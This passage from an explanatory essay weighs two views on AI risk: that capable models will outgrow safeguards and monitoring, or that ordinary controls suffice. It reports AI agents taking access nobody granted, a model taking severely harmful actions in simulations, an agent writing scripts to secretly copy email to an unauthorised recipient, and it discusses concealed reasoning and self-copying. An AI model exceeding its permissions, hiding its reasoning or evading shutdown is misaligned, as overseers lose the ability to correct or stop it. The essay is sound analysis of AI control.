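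The next step in the argument is that a more capable model will be better at getting round its restrictions and at hiding that it has done so. People would then lose the evidence they use to correct it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares conclude that a superintelligent system built with anything like today's methods would defeat its makers' safeguards and kill everyone. They stress that people would not get a second attempt. Russell raised the same problem in November when he asked, "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?"

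Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the question because they think superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is an incoherent idea, and that a system's power depends partly on what people allow it to do. An agent that can write any program is still harmless if nobody runs the program. The counterargument is that companies want agents that can act without asking, because those are more useful, and that OpenAI's agents took access nobody had given them.

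The two positions lead to different expectations about the next few years.

| | If ordinary controls are enough | If capable systems outgrow them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies that adopt strict isolation and monitoring | Have few serious incidents, even with better models | Go on having them, and the incidents get worse as models improve |
| Causes of the worst incidents | Mostly known precautions that somebody skipped | Increasingly, ways round precautions that people took |
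| Monitoring of what models write and do | Gets better with investment | Gets worse as models learn to conceal their reasoning |

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The main causes of the July incidents were largely skipped precautions, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. When Anthropic recreated one of its incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. If misbehaviour simply grew with capability, the newer models should have done worse. But 30% is still high, and Anthropic is unsure how far the simulation results apply to the real world. Its pre-release checks had also given no warning of misalignment this severe.

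A later incident doesn't clearly support either side. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training models to resist prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in the material a model reads. If so, a safety measure caused the behaviour, and another safeguard would have been needed to catch it.

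The two sides disagree most about whether people can go on learning from failures. Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied crashes, and after July the AI companies did something similar, pausing some of their work and adding safeguards. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that this works only while failures leave someone able to investigate. Joseph says that shutting down a dangerous agent requires people to trace the harm to it, find the computers it is running on and have some way to force them off. OpenAI could do all of this in July because the agents were running on its own computers. It would have been much harder if they had been running in a foreign data centre, or spread across many machines whose owners didn't know. Anthropic found that none of its models had copied itself out of its environment, so its incidents did not test whether people could shut down an agent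 that had.

Both sides could also be right about different systems. Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't know what comes after the world they describe, while Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. Ordinary controls could therefore work for years, making operators more confident with each success, and then fail against a system unlike any they had tested.
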